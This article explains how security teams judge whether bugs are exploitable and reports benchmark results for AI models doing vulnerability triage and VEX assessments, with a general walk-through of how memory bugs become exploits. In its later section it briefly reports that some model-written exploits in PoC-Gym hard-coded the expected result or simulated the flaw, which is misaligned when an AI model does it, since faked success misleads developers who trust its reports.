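# Whether AI assistants can tell exploitable bugs from dead ends

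## What it takes to show that a bug can or cannot be exploited

A bug is a defect in a program. Many bugs are only a nuisance, such as a button that does nothing or a total that comes out wrong. A vulnerability is a bug that lets someone break a security rule the program should enforce, for instance the rule that a visitor to a website cannot read other customers' files. An exploit is an input or program that uses a vulnerability to cause harm, and a bug is exploitable if someone could build an exploit for it under stated conditions.

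Software companies and volunteer maintainers usually receive more bug reports than they can fix at once, so someone has to sort the reports by whether they are real and how urgent they are. This is called triage. Large language models, the systems behind AI assistants, now produce many bug reports, and people also ask them to do triage. Triage was hard long before that because of how exploits work.

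### From a crash to running code

Suppose a website accepts photographs, and a program on its server, the thumbnailer, makes a preview of each one. Every photo file carries a caption, and a number at the start of the file gives the caption's length. The thumbnailer reserves 256 bytes of memory for the caption and copies in as many bytes as that number specifies. Its author forgot to check that the number is no larger than 256.

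Someone uploads a file with a caption of 10,000 bytes. The thumbnailer copies the caption past the end of the reserved space, overwrites the adjacent memory, and crashes. That file is a proof of concept, an input showing that the bug is real and that someone can trigger it. So far the damage is small, since previews stop only until the program restarts.

To do more than crash the program, an attacker needs to control the damage. A caption that is only slightly too long overwrites just the neighbouring record. If that record holds the size of another picture, the thumbnailer may return more bytes than the picture contains, letting the attacker read memory that should be out of reach. Practitioners call a limited power like this a primitive. Getting the right record next to the caption can be the hard part, because the layout of memory shifts with everything else the program does. Writing to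 memory is usually more useful to an attacker than reading it, because memory holds the addresses of functions the program will call later. An attacker who can overwrite one of those addresses can choose what the processor runs next, and may then achieve code execution, which means running commands of their choice on the server.

*ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) tests AI systems on bugs in Chrome's JavaScript engine. It divides the route from a bug to a working exploit into 16 checkpoints on five levels. An attacker reaches the faulty code, triggers the bug, gains primitives (basic abilities such as reading or writing memory) inside the engine's confined memory, extends them to the memory of the whole process and finally takes control. Lee and Brumley criticize earlier tests for counting a crash as success, which left out the hard part that comes after it.

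Several things can stop an attack, including mitigations, which are defences that make a bug harder or impossible to exploit without removing it. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) describes the common ones. Address randomisation moves code and data to unpredictable places each time a program starts, so the attacker in the example would not know which address to write. A read primitive can defeat this protection by revealing the address, but without one the attacker may only be able to crash the program. A stack canary is a secret value placed on the stack, the area of memory where a program tracks its function calls. An overflow there changes the value, so the program can detect the overflow. A canary would not protect the thumbnailer if the caption is stored in a different area of memory. A sandbox limits what an attacker can reach even after corrupting memory.

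Whether a bug can be exploited also depends on privileges. If only the site's administrators can upload photographs, and they can already run any command on the server, the bug gives them nothing new and breaks no security rule. The same kernel bug can be exploitable on one Linux machine but not on another because of a setting called user namespaces, which controls whether ordinary processes can gain extra privileges inside the kernel and so reach more of its code.

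The attacker may also be unable to reach the faulty code. Perhaps the upload form rejects captions longer than 200 characters, or the company built the thumbnailer without caption support. The Linux kernel documentation's *CVEs*, a page on the numbered entries in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities, warns that any one system uses only a small part of the kernel's source code, so many entries are irrelevant to a given user.

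All of these obstacles come from the bug's surroundings, which can change. If a colleague later adds a second upload route that skips the length check, the thumbnailer's bug becomes exploitable again, even though nobody has changed the faulty line.

### Overstatements and false dead ends

A dead end is a lead that nobody can turn into an exploit under the stated conditions. An assessor can mistake a dead end for an exploitable bug or dismiss an exploitable bug as a dead end.

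| | An exploit is possible under the stated conditions | No exploit is possible under the stated conditions |
|---|---|---|
| **Verdict: exploitable** | Correct | Overstatement (a false positive) |
| **Verdict: not exploitable** | False dead end (a false negative) | Correct: a dead end |

An overstatement is any claim, beyond what the evidence supports, that a bug is real, exploitable or severe. This definition is slightly broader than the table's cell for overstatement. A report that infers code execution from a crash alone is an overstatement even if someone later proves it right. An overstatement wastes the time of whoever checks it, while a false dead end leaves an exploitable bug in place and discourages anyone from looking at it again.

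An assessor's false positive rate is the share of harmless cases it calls vulnerable, and its false negative rate is the share of real vulnerabilities it calls safe. How far to trust a particular verdict depends on both rates and on the base rate, which is the share of real vulnerabilities among all the cases examined.

Suppose 1,000 reports arrive and 50 of them describe real vulnerabilities, a base rate of 5%. An assessor with a false positive rate of 10% and a false negative rate of 20% will flag 40 of the 50 real ones and 95 of the 950 harmless ones. Only 40 of the 135 alarms are right, about 30%. Raise the base rate to 50% and the same assessor is right in 400 of 450 alarms, or 89%. Statisticians call this share precision. With *b* for the base rate, FPR for the false positive rate and FNR for the false negative rate:

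precision = *b*(1 − FNR) / [*b*(1 − FNR) + (1 − *b*)FPR]

When the base rate is low, an assessor's "safe" verdicts can also be nearly all correct even though it misses many of the real vulnerabilities. In the first case, the assessor calls 865 reports safe and is right about 99% of them, but the ten it gets wrong are a fifth of all the real vulnerabilities. A test with equal numbers of safe and vulnerable programs can therefore be a poor guide to how well an assessor would do on a real queue of reports.

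An assessor is well calibrated if their stated confidence matches how often they are right. If a well-calibrated assessor marks 100 bugs "90% sure this is harmless", about ten should turn out to be dangerous. Such an assessor can make many mistakes and still be useful, because readers can use the stated doubts to decide where to check.

### Why the two verdicts need different proof

A working exploit proves that a bug can be exploited. *How Exploits Impact Computer Science Theory*, a commentary in *Communications of the ACM*, calls an exploit "a constructive proof of vulnerability". Proving that a bug cannot be exploited is harder. Suciu, Nelson and colleagues (2021), in *Expected Exploitability*, point out that it requires reasoning about all the states a program could enter after something has gone wrong, and nobody has a list of those states. They conclude that "not exploitable" labels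 are less reliable than "exploitable" ones, and that this biases data sets built on such labels.

In *Weird machines, exploitability, and provable unexploitability*, the security researcher Thomas Dullien formally treats a program as an imperfect imitation of the machine its developer intended. A bug can put the computer into what he calls a weird state, one that doesn't exist in the intended machine. The program's instructions keep running from there on data that no longer means what it should, and an attacker who chooses the inputs can in effect program this accidental machine. Showing that a bug cannot be exploited therefore requires showing that no sequence of inputs, starting from any weird state the bug makes reachable, can break a security rule.

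Dullien studied exploitability in a toy program that stores up to 5,000 pairs of passwords and secrets and releases a secret only to someone who supplies its password. The security rule is that an attacker who submits *n* inputs has at most an *n* in 2³² chance of obtaining the secret, which is no better than guessing. He wrote the program twice, once with a plain array and once with linked lists, and allowed the attacker to flip one bit of memory of their choice. He proved that the array version was immune to this attacker and the linked-list version was exploitable, although the two do the same job. In his view, non-exploitability is "the exception, not the rule" when the attacker has enough time to prepare. Many real bugs give an attacker less control than this. But a browser or a kernel is also far more complicated than this program, and Dullien argues that complexity helps the attacker.

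In practice, a negative verdict nearly always rests on failed attempts, which show only that one person or system, with certain tools and a certain amount of time, did not find a way to exploit the bug. The label "not exploitable" leaves out those limits. A usable verdict on the thumbnailer would include the software version, the mitigations in force, the access the attacker starts with and the effort spent. For example, one specialist spent three days on version 2.3, running on 64-bit Linux with address randomisation on, and found no exploit for an attacker who can only use the public upload form. Anyone who later changes one of those conditions would then know that the verdict may no longer hold.

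A verdict that a bug can be exploited also has a limited scope, though a narrow scope is less of a problem here. In 2014 Tavis Ormandy of Project Zero, Google's team of vulnerability researchers, disclosed a flaw in glibc, a basic library that most Linux programs use. The flaw wrote a single zero byte past the end of a buffer. Evans (2014), who helped to exploit it, reported that people were sceptical at first because the library had checks against tampering with its memory records. Google Project Zero (2014) complained that people had "largely dismissed" the issue and lowered its severity, and published a working exploit for the 32-bit version of Fedora 20, a Linux distribution. *Further hardening glibc malloc* (scarybeastsecurity, 2017), a blog post, recalls that "the only thing to do was to write an exploit" and adds that choosing a 32-bit target avoided the need to defeat address randomisation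 thoroughly. The exploit settled the question for that system, but for others Project Zero could say only that exploitation was possible.

### Bugs that people wrongly judged harmless

Daniel J. Bernstein, who wrote the mail server qmail, offered a security guarantee for it. In 2005 Georgi Guninski published three flaws in qmail that appear when a program handles gigabytes of data at once. Bernstein denied the claim because nobody gives that much memory to qmail-smtpd, the component that receives mail from the network. He was right about that component, which ran with a limit of roughly 7 megabytes on a current Debian system. Fifteen years later, the security firm Qualys noticed that a second component, qmail-local, contained the same faulty code, that outsiders could reach it by sending mail, and that none of the qmail packages it examined limited that component's memory. Qualys' *Remote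 Code Execution in qmail (CVE-2005-1513)* (2020) describes a reliable exploit that runs commands as almost any user except the system administrator. Bernstein replied that he ran every qmail service under a memory limit and recommended that others do so. His verdict may well have held for systems with those limits, but the default installations did not have them.

The same advisory has a good example of how to word a negative result. The exploit failed against programs built with stricter protection for their table of function addresses, but Qualys wrote that this did not make such programs unexploitable, since other methods might exist.

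A more recent misjudgement involved Ivanti, which sells appliances that give employees remote access to company networks. One of its products had a buffer overflow in which an attacker could write only digits and full stops, and Ivanti judged that attackers could not use it to run code remotely. It also did not count the flaw as a way of knocking the device offline, according to a company statement quoted in ITPro's *Hackers are targeting Ivanti VPN users again*. Ivanti fixed the flaw on 11 February 2025 as an ordinary product bug, which gave customers little reason to hurry. Rapid7's *Ivanti Connect Secure CVE-2025-22457 exploited in the wild* (2025) recounts that on 3 April Ivanti acknowledged that attackers were using it for remote code execution. Google's Mandiant division suspected a group linked to China. The restriction to digits and full stops made an exploit harder to write, but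 Ivanti had treated it as making one impossible.

Single cases cannot show how common such errors are. Zou, Li and colleagues (2021), in *SyzScope*, came closer to measuring the rate by re-examining bugs from syzbot, an automated service that feeds the Linux kernel unusual inputs and reports the errors that result. At the time, syzbot found a new bug in less than half a day on average, and developers took 51 days to fix one. Developers decide what to fix first using the error type given in each report's label. That label describes only the first error, because the tool stops there.

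The researchers let the kernel keep running. They varied the triggering inputs, searched the code further along for dangerous operations, and used symbolic execution, a technique that treats attacker-controlled bytes as unknowns and solves for values that would make the program follow a given path. They classed a bug as high-risk if it gave a write primitive, let an attacker influence which function the kernel calls, or made the kernel release memory it should not. All other bugs, including those that only read out-of-bounds memory, counted as low-risk.

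Of 1,170 bugs labelled low-risk, 183 (just under 16%) turned out to have a high-risk effect. Of those 183, 173 gave a write primitive and 42 gave a way to redirect the kernel's execution. High-risk effects were more common among bugs whose first symptom was an improper read (137 of 287) than among those whose first symptom was a crash or a failed internal check (46 of 883). One improper read, in code that handles network traffic, gave control over what the kernel ran. Developers had fixed it after almost four months, but nobody had entered it in the catalogue of vulnerabilities.

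The 16% could be higher or lower than the true rate of false dead ends. It could be too high because Zou and colleagues did not build full exploits or try to get past the kernel's mitigations, and they assumed that an attacker could fill the relevant memory with chosen data. They wrote working demonstrations of hijacked execution for three bugs, and some of the other 180 may be dead ends on a well-defended machine. The figure could also be too low, because the search ran for at most eight hours on one processor core for each bug. When the team inspected 83 bugs by hand, they found nine for which the tool had missed some primitives. They discovered three of those gaps by raising one time limit from four hours to sixteen.

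Such errors do harm by delaying fixes. Syzbot reported a memory bug that could give attackers full control of most Android phones, and Linux developers fixed it in 52 days. The fix then took more than a year to reach Android because nobody recognised what the bug could do until attackers were caught using it.

The kernel's maintainers warn in their documentation that almost any kernel bug might be exploitable, and that this is often not evident when the bug is fixed. They therefore assign a CVE number to any bug fix they identify as a potential security matter and leave users to work out which ones concern them. This policy makes it less likely that an exploitable bug is dismissed as harmless, but it also produces many entries that will never matter to a particular user.

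### Severity scores

Most of the industry grades vulnerabilities with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, or CVSS. An assessor records how an attacker reaches the target, how complex the attack is, what privileges it needs and how much damage it does, and a formula turns the answers into a base score of up to 10. In the current versions, a score below 4 is low, 4.0 to 6.9 is medium, 7.0 to 8.9 is high and 9.0 or above is critical. *Vulnerability Metrics*, a page of the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD), cautions that CVSS measures severity and "is not a measure of risk". Rapid7 (2023) likewise explains that the base score should not be used alone to assess risk, and that a score which also accounts for current threats and the user's own environment comes much closer. NVD analysts also assume the worst when a vendor withholds details, so a vulnerability published without any gets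 a 10, which is a defensible precaution but regularly leads to overstated scores.

The scores predict exploits poorly. Suciu and colleagues compared them with evidence of functional exploits, meaning exploits that achieve the vulnerability's full effect, in a collection of 103,137 vulnerabilities. At any cut-off on the exploitability part of CVSS version 3, at most 19% of the vulnerabilities above it had a functional exploit within a year. Microsoft's exploitability index and Red Hat's severity ratings, both set by experts, reached at most 45%. The true figures could be higher, because some exploits may have been kept secret. The scores do badly partly because analysts set them once and don't update them as new information comes out. The researchers also trained a model on material published after disclosure, including proof-of-concept code, and it reached a precision of 86% a month after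 disclosure.

Until April 2026, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which runs the National Vulnerability Database, added its own severity score even when the organisation that submitted a vulnerability had already supplied one. It no longer does so routinely, citing a 263% rise in submissions between 2020 and 2025 (NIST, 2026).

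## Telling vulnerable code from code that only looks vulnerable

Suppose an assistant reads two versions of the thumbnailer's copying code, the original and one with an added line that rejects captions longer than 256 bytes. Both copy bytes from a stranger's file into a fixed amount of memory, so an assistant that only recognises risky-looking code will flag both. To judge them correctly, the assistant must notice the added line and work out that an attacker can't get past it.

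Researchers tested language models in 2024 with PrimeVul, a data set that pairs functions containing a real vulnerability with the same functions after the fix. The models of the time rarely judged both versions correctly, as Liu and Gao recount in *Trusting the Tool* (2026). In September 2026 Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, released a new test of the same skill, the Deception Benchmark. AWS calls it the first to measure whether AI can tell real vulnerabilities from false alarms. PrimeVul tested this earlier, but the new benchmark also covers cases in which the code stays the same and only its surroundings differ.

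### How Amazon built the benchmark

AWS's announcement, *The state of AI for security*, describes 14,822 code samples in 16 programming languages. They cover more than 70 categories of the Common Weakness Enumeration, a standard catalogue of software flaws. A model reads each sample and classifies it as vulnerable or safe, without hints, tools or a second attempt. About half the samples are vulnerable, so random guessing would score about 50%.

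The safe samples contain a pattern that often signals a vulnerability and something that makes it harmless. In one example, a web page uses text from a visitor to query a database. Code like this often allows SQL injection, in which an attacker hides database commands in the text. Here the program sends the text separately from the query, so the database never runs the text as a command.

Only 9,695 of the samples count towards a model's score. Of these, 6,988 are code-level challenges, in which a vulnerable and a safe variant differ by a small fix. The other 2,707 are environment-gated challenges, which keep the code and change the conditions in which it runs. For instance, a program may let an attacker make a company's server send requests to other machines on its internal network. A network policy in Kubernetes, a common system for running server software, can block those requests and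 turn the bug into a dead end. The model has to take the policy into account as well as the code. (VEX-Bench, another benchmark, tests whether a known flaw affects a particular program.)

AWS mixed the remaining 5,127 samples in with the scored ones, which makes it harder to tune a system to the test. It also publishes the samples without their labels, and developers send in their predictions for scoring.

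AWS generated the samples, tested them on leading models and revised those that the models classified correctly to make them harder. It left out samples that models could easily classify, as Pogorelec reports in *AWS puts AI vulnerability detection to the test* (2026). The process used tens of billions of tokens, the word fragments that language models process.

Samples written to mislead can also mislead whoever labels them. Several reviewers therefore re-examined every label without seeing one another's answers or the reasoning behind the original label. When they disagreed, AWS had someone weigh the original reasoning against the sample, and people reviewed any case still unsettled. The process continued until independent reviewers contested fewer than 3% of the scored samples. AWS moved samples with disputed labels to the unscored pool rather than correcting the labels, so a reviewer's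 mistake could remove a sample from scoring but not introduce a wrong label.

People then checked 100 random scored samples and found no errors, which is still compatible with an error rate of up to about 3%. That would barely affect a false positive rate of 90%, but it is larger than most of the false negative rates that AWS measured with its simpler prompt. Removing contested samples probably also made the benchmark less ambiguous than real triage, where experienced reviewers disagree about some reports.

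### Asking for a verdict and asking for an exploit

AWS tested 12 models with two prompts. The direct prompt asks whether the code is vulnerable. The proof-of-exploit prompt asks the model to argue that an attack would work before calling the code vulnerable. Nobody runs the attack to check the argument. The table gives the error rates of seven of the models: three versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus, two of OpenAI's GPT models, Meta's Llama 3.3 and Mistral Large.

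| Model | False positive rate, direct | False negative rate, direct | False positive rate, proof of exploit | False negative rate, proof of exploit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 41.5% | 5.2% | 24.9% | 16.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 95.7% | 0.2% | 32.5% | 16.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 91.3% | 0.1% | 42.7% | 7.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 92.5% | 0.9% | 58.6% | 23.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.0% | 1.5% | 10.1% | 33.6% |
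| Llama 3.3 70B | 84.2% | 1.1% | 10.2% | 44.2% |
| Mistral Large | 99.0% | 0.0% | 49.3% | 20.6% |

With the direct prompt, all 12 models caught about 95% or more of the vulnerabilities, but every model except Opus 5 also flagged about three quarters or more of the safe code. Mistral Large caught every vulnerability but flagged 99% of the safe samples too, so its perfect detection rate is no evidence that it understood the code.

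A model can also reach the correct verdict for the wrong reason. *Beyond True or False* (2026) compared ten models' verdicts with their explanations. The models reasoned correctly about both the vulnerable and the patched version of the same code in fewer than 30% of responses. In one setting, Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, flagged more than 80% of the vulnerable samples but correctly explained the flaw in fewer than 10%. The Deception Benchmark scores only the verdict, so a model gets credit for flagging a vulnerable sample even if it identifies the wrong line as the flaw.

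Asking for proof of an exploit cut the false positive rates by 17 to 74 percentage points, but the models then missed between 7% and 44% of the vulnerabilities. This is probably because the prompt changes what a model does when it is unsure. A model given the direct prompt flags code that merely looks suspicious, while one given the proof-of-exploit prompt answers "safe" if it cannot describe a working attack. Failing to think of an attack doesn't show that none exists, so the model dismisses some exploitable bugs as dead ends.

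Asking for proof removes false alarms but adds false dead ends, and the balance varies a lot between models. On 100 safe and 100 vulnerable samples, it would remove about 17 of Opus 5's false alarms and add about 12 false dead ends. Opus 5's overall accuracy rises only from 77.3% to 79.3%. GPT-5.4 has 71 fewer false alarms and 32 more false dead ends. Opus 4.6 has the best tradeoff, with 49 fewer false alarms and seven more false dead ends, though it still flags 43% of the safe code.

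AWS considers false positive and false negative rates below 10% necessary for production use, and no model achieved both with either prompt. GPT-5.4's false positive rate was less than a point above the limit, but it missed a third of the vulnerabilities.

Newer models did not always do better. The direct false positive rate rose from 81.0% for GPT-5.4 to 87.8% for GPT-5.5 and 92.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Among Anthropic's models, it fell from 95.7% for Opus 4.8 to 41.5% for Opus 5, a large enough drop to suggest that the problem is not a fixed limit of language models.

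AWS found the models even weaker on the environment-gated challenges, where they flagged the code and ignored the network policy next to it. *Unearned Confidence*, a blog post by Checkmarx, which sells code security tools, describes Opus 4.6 making a similar mistake on real software. The tester asked whether developers had properly fixed a file-upload flaw in OpenEMR, an open-source medical records system. The model answered that the fix was insufficient because the main protection was optional. It had treated a check against a list of permitted file types as a minor detail and missed that the check is on by default. The model corrected itself once the tester pointed out both facts, so it could evidently follow the argument, though it had not looked for the facts on its own.

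### What the error rates mean for a queue of reports

Half of the benchmark's code is vulnerable, which is probably a higher share than in most report queues. If 500 of 1,000 reports described real vulnerabilities, Opus 5 with the direct prompt would flag 474 of them along with 208 harmless ones, so about 70% of its alarms would be right.

Now suppose only 50 of the 1,000 reports are real, a base rate of 5%. The model flags 47 of them, but also 394 of the 950 harmless reports. Only 47 of its 441 flags are correct, or about 11%.

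In the same queue, 556 of its 559 "safe" verdicts are correct, or 99.5%, but calling all 1,000 reports safe without reading them would already be right 95% of the time. Setting those 559 reports aside would still cut a team's queue by more than half and miss only three vulnerabilities. At a base rate of 50%, about 92% of the "safe" verdicts would be correct, and the team would miss 26 vulnerabilities.

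The next table applies the same calculation to other results and to a hypothetical model with error rates of exactly 10%, the threshold for AWS's minimum.

| 1,000 reports, 50 of them real | Real vulnerabilities flagged | Real vulnerabilities missed | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5, direct | 47 | 3 | 394 | 11% |
| Opus 5, proof of exploit | 42 | 8 | 237 | 15% |
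| GPT-5.4, proof of exploit | 33 | 17 | 96 | 26% |
| Imaginary model with 10% error rates | 45 | 5 | 95 | 32% |

Even the imaginary model would raise two false alarms for every real vulnerability it found. Opus 5's false positive rate would have to fall from 41.5% to about 5% for half of its direct alarms to be right at this base rate.

Whether a team should ask for proof depends on how much time it can spend checking alarms. With the proof-of-exploit prompt, Opus 5 raises about 158 fewer false alarms but misses about six more vulnerabilities, or roughly 27 fewer alarms to check for each additional vulnerability missed. If a check takes an hour, a browser company may gladly spend 27 hours to find one more vulnerability, but a volunteer who maintains a library at weekends probably doesn't have the time.

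All of this assumes that harmless reports in a real queue are as hard to identify as Amazon's safe samples, but most are probably easier.

### How far the results carry over

The benchmark consists of samples that models found hard, so its error rates don't represent ordinary code. *Are Frontier LLMs Ready for Cybersecurity?* (Dahiya, Nehra and colleagues, 2026) gives a rough idea of the difference. It reports results for two of the same models on 150 functions from VulnLLM-R, an existing test set that did not go through Amazon's selection. Claude Opus 4.7 had a false positive rate of 36% on those functions, compared with 85.5% on Amazon's benchmark with the direct prompt. GPT-5.4 had a rate of 33%, compared with 81.0%.

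The comparison is loose because the prompts differed and the smaller test had only 72 harmless functions, so Opus 4.7's 36% represents 26 false alarms. The smaller test's detection rates are not comparable with Amazon's either, because Dahiya and colleagues counted a vulnerability as found only if the model also named the right category of flaw. But the gap in false-alarm rates is wide enough to suggest that selection explains much of Amazon's worrying numbers. Even with Opus 4.7's error rates on the easier set, only about 12% of its alarms would be correct in a queue where 5% of the functions were vulnerable.

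The way AWS selected samples can also distort the ranking of models. AWS tested samples on some models and kept the ones that fooled them, so those models would tend to score lower than equally good models that weren't used for selection. AWS does not name these models in its announcement, so some of Opus 5's lead may come from this effect. The ranking also omits Google's models and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which AWS notes crossed OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for cyber capability. The results therefore do not show how well the strongest models of late 2026 can tell vulnerable code from code that only looks vulnerable.

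Both organisations have a commercial interest in their results. In June, three months before the benchmark came out, AWS (2026) announced that its Security Agent would simulate exploits in an isolated environment and give customers "proof of exploit". The agent is part of Continuum, a product line that AWS markets as a way to learn "what is real and what is noise". Neha Rungta, who co-wrote the benchmark's announcement, helped to shape Continuum. A finding that general-purpose models raise too many false alarms on their own is convenient for a company that sells validation. However, AWS published an unflattering result for its own model, Nova 2 Lite, which flagged 89.2% of the safe code with the direct prompt, and it did not claim that its security products would pass the test. Dahiya and colleagues work for SuperIntel, whose specialised model had the lowest false positive rate in their comparison,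 at 9.7%.

The most important practical limit of AWS's results is that the model had to judge the code in a single pass, without opening other files or running anything. Few professionals would decide whether code is exploitable that way. AWS excluded tools on purpose to measure the model's own understanding. Its results therefore describe one component of a security tool, and the rest of the tool might catch many of the errors.

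### Whether more passes or running the code would help

An agent, a model that can use tools over many steps, can confirm an attack by carrying it out, but no comparable test confirms that code is safe. AWS argues that further attempts merely "re-sample the same judgment". If the model cannot tell a working mitigation from a broken one, asking it again will not supply the missing knowledge.

A small pilot by Liu and Gao supports this. DeepSeek's chat model, given some facts from a code-analysis program, judged both versions correctly in 11 of 30 PrimeVul pairs. When Liu and Gao asked it to revisit its verdicts, the number fell to nine. It changed seven verdicts, and five of those changes turned a correct "safe" into a false alarm. Thirty pairs are too few to establish that revisiting verdicts makes them worse, but there was no sign that it helped.

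Tools that let a model read more code don't remove false alarms either. *LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale* (2026) tested several kinds of detector on whole projects, including the coding agents Claude Code and Codex, which made about 21 and 32 tool calls per reported warning. The paper attributed 861 of 5,896 false positives to missing context from other functions and 3,734 to misclassifying particular points in a program. Reading more code may help with missing context, but misclassification is closer to the faulty judgement that AWS has in mind.

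An extra pass can do more than repeat the same judgement if there is something definite to check. In their main experiment, Liu and Gao gave 11 model configurations notes about functions from PrimeVul, some of them false. False notes that a safety check existed lowered the detection of real vulnerabilities by up to 19 percentage points. False warnings that a check was missing did much less damage, because the models often found the check in the code. The researchers then had one model compare each note with the code in a separate call, and showed it which notes had failed. On 300 new pairs, its accuracy when given false assurances rose by 12 points. A second model gained about half as much, which was not statistically significant, so the benefit may depend on the model.

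Running code is a stronger check because the result doesn't depend on the model's judgement. In Checkmarx's second test, Opus 4.6 proposed two ways around another OpenEMR fix, and one of them worked. The tester then falsely told the model that the working attack had failed. The model accepted this and gave a plausible explanation of why browsers would block the attack. If it had been able to run the attack itself, it could have seen that the tester was wrong.

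*SoK* (2026), a survey with contributors from NIST, found that agents had discovered, validated and patched vulnerabilities in real software without human help even before the restricted frontier models of 2026. *AnyPoC* (2026) argues for requiring a test that triggers the reported bug, since a test that runs gives a developer much more evidence than a written hypothesis.

An exploit that seems to succeed needs checking too. When *PoC-Gym* (2026) tested model-written exploits for 20 known vulnerabilities in Java software, many appeared to work but did not. Some had the expected result written into them, and others simulated the vulnerability instead of attacking the real code. Developers can guard against this with canary checks, which plant a secret on the target and accept only an exploit that retrieves it.

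Results also depend on how the program's responses are judged. Dahiya and colleagues had agents attack five purpose-built web applications containing 118 known vulnerabilities. The agents sent real requests to the running applications, but when Gemini 3.1 Pro judged the responses, they found 48 of the vulnerabilities and reported 45 that did not exist. A version that compared the responses using fixed rules found 68. The researchers say these rules cannot produce false positives "by construction", but elsewhere they say only that the system's false positive rate is below 20%.

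That version still left 50 of the 118 vulnerabilities unconfirmed, and Amazon's argument holds here. If an agent sends the forged request and the network policy blocks it, the agent has learned something it couldn't have learned by rereading the code, but the policy might still let a different request through.

A security tool can report "no exploit found" and leave the bug for someone else to investigate. The Deception Benchmark accepts only "vulnerable" or "safe", so an agent must still choose one after every attack it can think of has failed.

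## Deciding whether a known flaw affects a particular program

The company that runs the thumbnailer probably didn't write all of it. Suppose it uses someone else's library to read photo files, and a researcher publishes a vulnerability in that library. The company has to find out whether an attacker could use the flaw against the thumbnailer. In AWS's Deception Benchmark, a model decides whether one piece of code is vulnerable. Here the company already knows the library is vulnerable, and the answer depends on how another program, often hundreds of thousands of lines long, uses it.

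Automatic scanners list the libraries in a program and look up their versions in databases of known vulnerabilities. A match shows that the thumbnailer contains a faulty version of the library, but not that the program ever runs the faulty part or that a stranger's photo can trigger the flaw.

### Reasons for answering "not affected"

Suppliers can publish whether a known flaw affects their products in a format called Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange, or VEX, which customers' tools can read automatically. *Minimum Requirements for Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange (VEX)* (2023), published by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), requires each statement to give a product one of four statuses for one vulnerability: affected, not affected, fixed or under investigation. A supplier who answers "not affected" must explain why, either in free text or by choosing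 one of five standard reasons.

| Standard reason | How it could apply to the thumbnailer |
|---|---|
| Component not present | The thumbnailer doesn't include the library. |
| Vulnerable code not present | The company built the library without the faulty function. |
| Vulnerable code not in execute path | The faulty function is there, but the thumbnailer never calls it. |
| Vulnerable code cannot be controlled by adversary | The thumbnailer calls the function only on the company's own logo. |
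| Inline mitigations already exist | An earlier step, which users cannot turn off, rejects every file that would trigger the flaw. |

The last two reasons cover code that runs but an attacker cannot exploit. CISA's *Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange (VEX)* (2022), a guide to the five reasons, gives the example of a buffer overflow that can occur when a program multiplies two numbers. If one of the numbers is always 1, the overflow never happens, even if the faulty line runs every day. A tool that checks only whether the program can reach that line would raise a false alarm.

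A program's settings can also keep attackers from reaching a known flaw. Version 8.2.6 of the database MongoDB includes an old copy of Brotli, a compression library with a known flaw. *SCARVA* (Barsch, Nogueira and colleagues, 2026) classes MongoDB as not affected because its default settings select other compression methods for network messages, so an attacker's data never reaches the faulty code.

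A VEX statement is only its author's assertion and, according to CISA's guide, is not meant as a "discussion-ending declaration". The author must be a person or an organisation. A supplier may record which tool produced the verdict but remains responsible for it, even if the tool is an AI agent.

### How often agents get the verdict right

*VEX-BENCH* (Shi, Tsien and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 75 real cases from 35 popular open-source projects written in Python, Java or Go. The median project has about 273,000 lines of code. The agent receives a project's source code and the catalogue number of a vulnerability in one of its libraries. It can search the web, and has ten minutes to decide whether the project is affected and, if not, why.

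Five people with experience in software engineering and security labelled the cases, spending about half an hour on each. They first labelled the same 15 cases independently. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.667, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. They then settled on common criteria and divided up the remaining cases. A second person checked every label, and 88.3% stayed the same.

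Of the 75 projects, 22 (29.3%) counted as affected, so an assessor who always answered "not affected" would be right 71% of the time. Shi and colleagues ran nine models three times each. The table shows approximate counts for three of the models and two conventional scanners, calculated from average precision and recall (the share of affected projects found).

| | Affected projects found (of 22) | Affected projects missed | False alarms (of 53 unaffected projects) |
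|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 19 | 3 | 6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 16 | 6 | 2 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 12 | 10 | 3 |
| OSV-Scanner | 17 | 5 | 45 |
| Trivy | 13 | 9 | 37 |

GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.6 are almost equally accurate, at 89.3% and 88.4%, but they make different mistakes. A company relying on GPT-5.5 would leave about twice as many affected projects unfixed as one relying on Opus 4.6, but it would investigate fewer false alarms. About one in ten of GPT-5.5's "not affected" verdicts is wrong, compared with about one in twenty for Opus 4.6. Some of this difference may be due to chance, since GPT-5.5's recall had a standard deviation of nine percentage points, or two projects, between runs. The weakest models, MiniMax-M2.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, scored 71% and 73%, hardly better than always answering "not affected".

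Both scanners flagged most of the unaffected projects. Checking whether a program calls the vulnerable function helps only a little. On the 30 Go projects, turning on this check cut OSV-Scanner's false alarms from 22 to 15 but made it miss one of the seven affected projects. Another tool, govulncheck, could analyse only 19 of the 30 because it must build a project before checking it.

The comparison probably favors the agents. Shi and colleagues took their cases from proposed code changes that mention a vulnerability and update a library. Scanners prompt many such changes, so the benchmark may contain few of the unaffected projects that a scanner would correctly not flag. Scanners are also far cheaper to run on every library in a program. A verdict cost $1.08 on average with GPT-5.5 and $0.60 with Opus 4.6, though both are much less than the cost of half an hour of an expert's time. A team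 could use a scanner to pick out cases and an agent to judge them, but the agent would never see the affected projects that the scanner missed.

### When the verdict is right but the reason is wrong

GPT-5.5 gave the right verdict in 89.3% of cases (67), but matched the annotators on both verdict and reason in only 78.2% (about 59). "Affected" verdicts need no further reason, so the difference comes entirely from the roughly 51 projects that GPT-5.5 correctly judged unaffected. In about one in six of those, it gave a different reason from the annotators. For Opus 4.6, the figure is about one in five.

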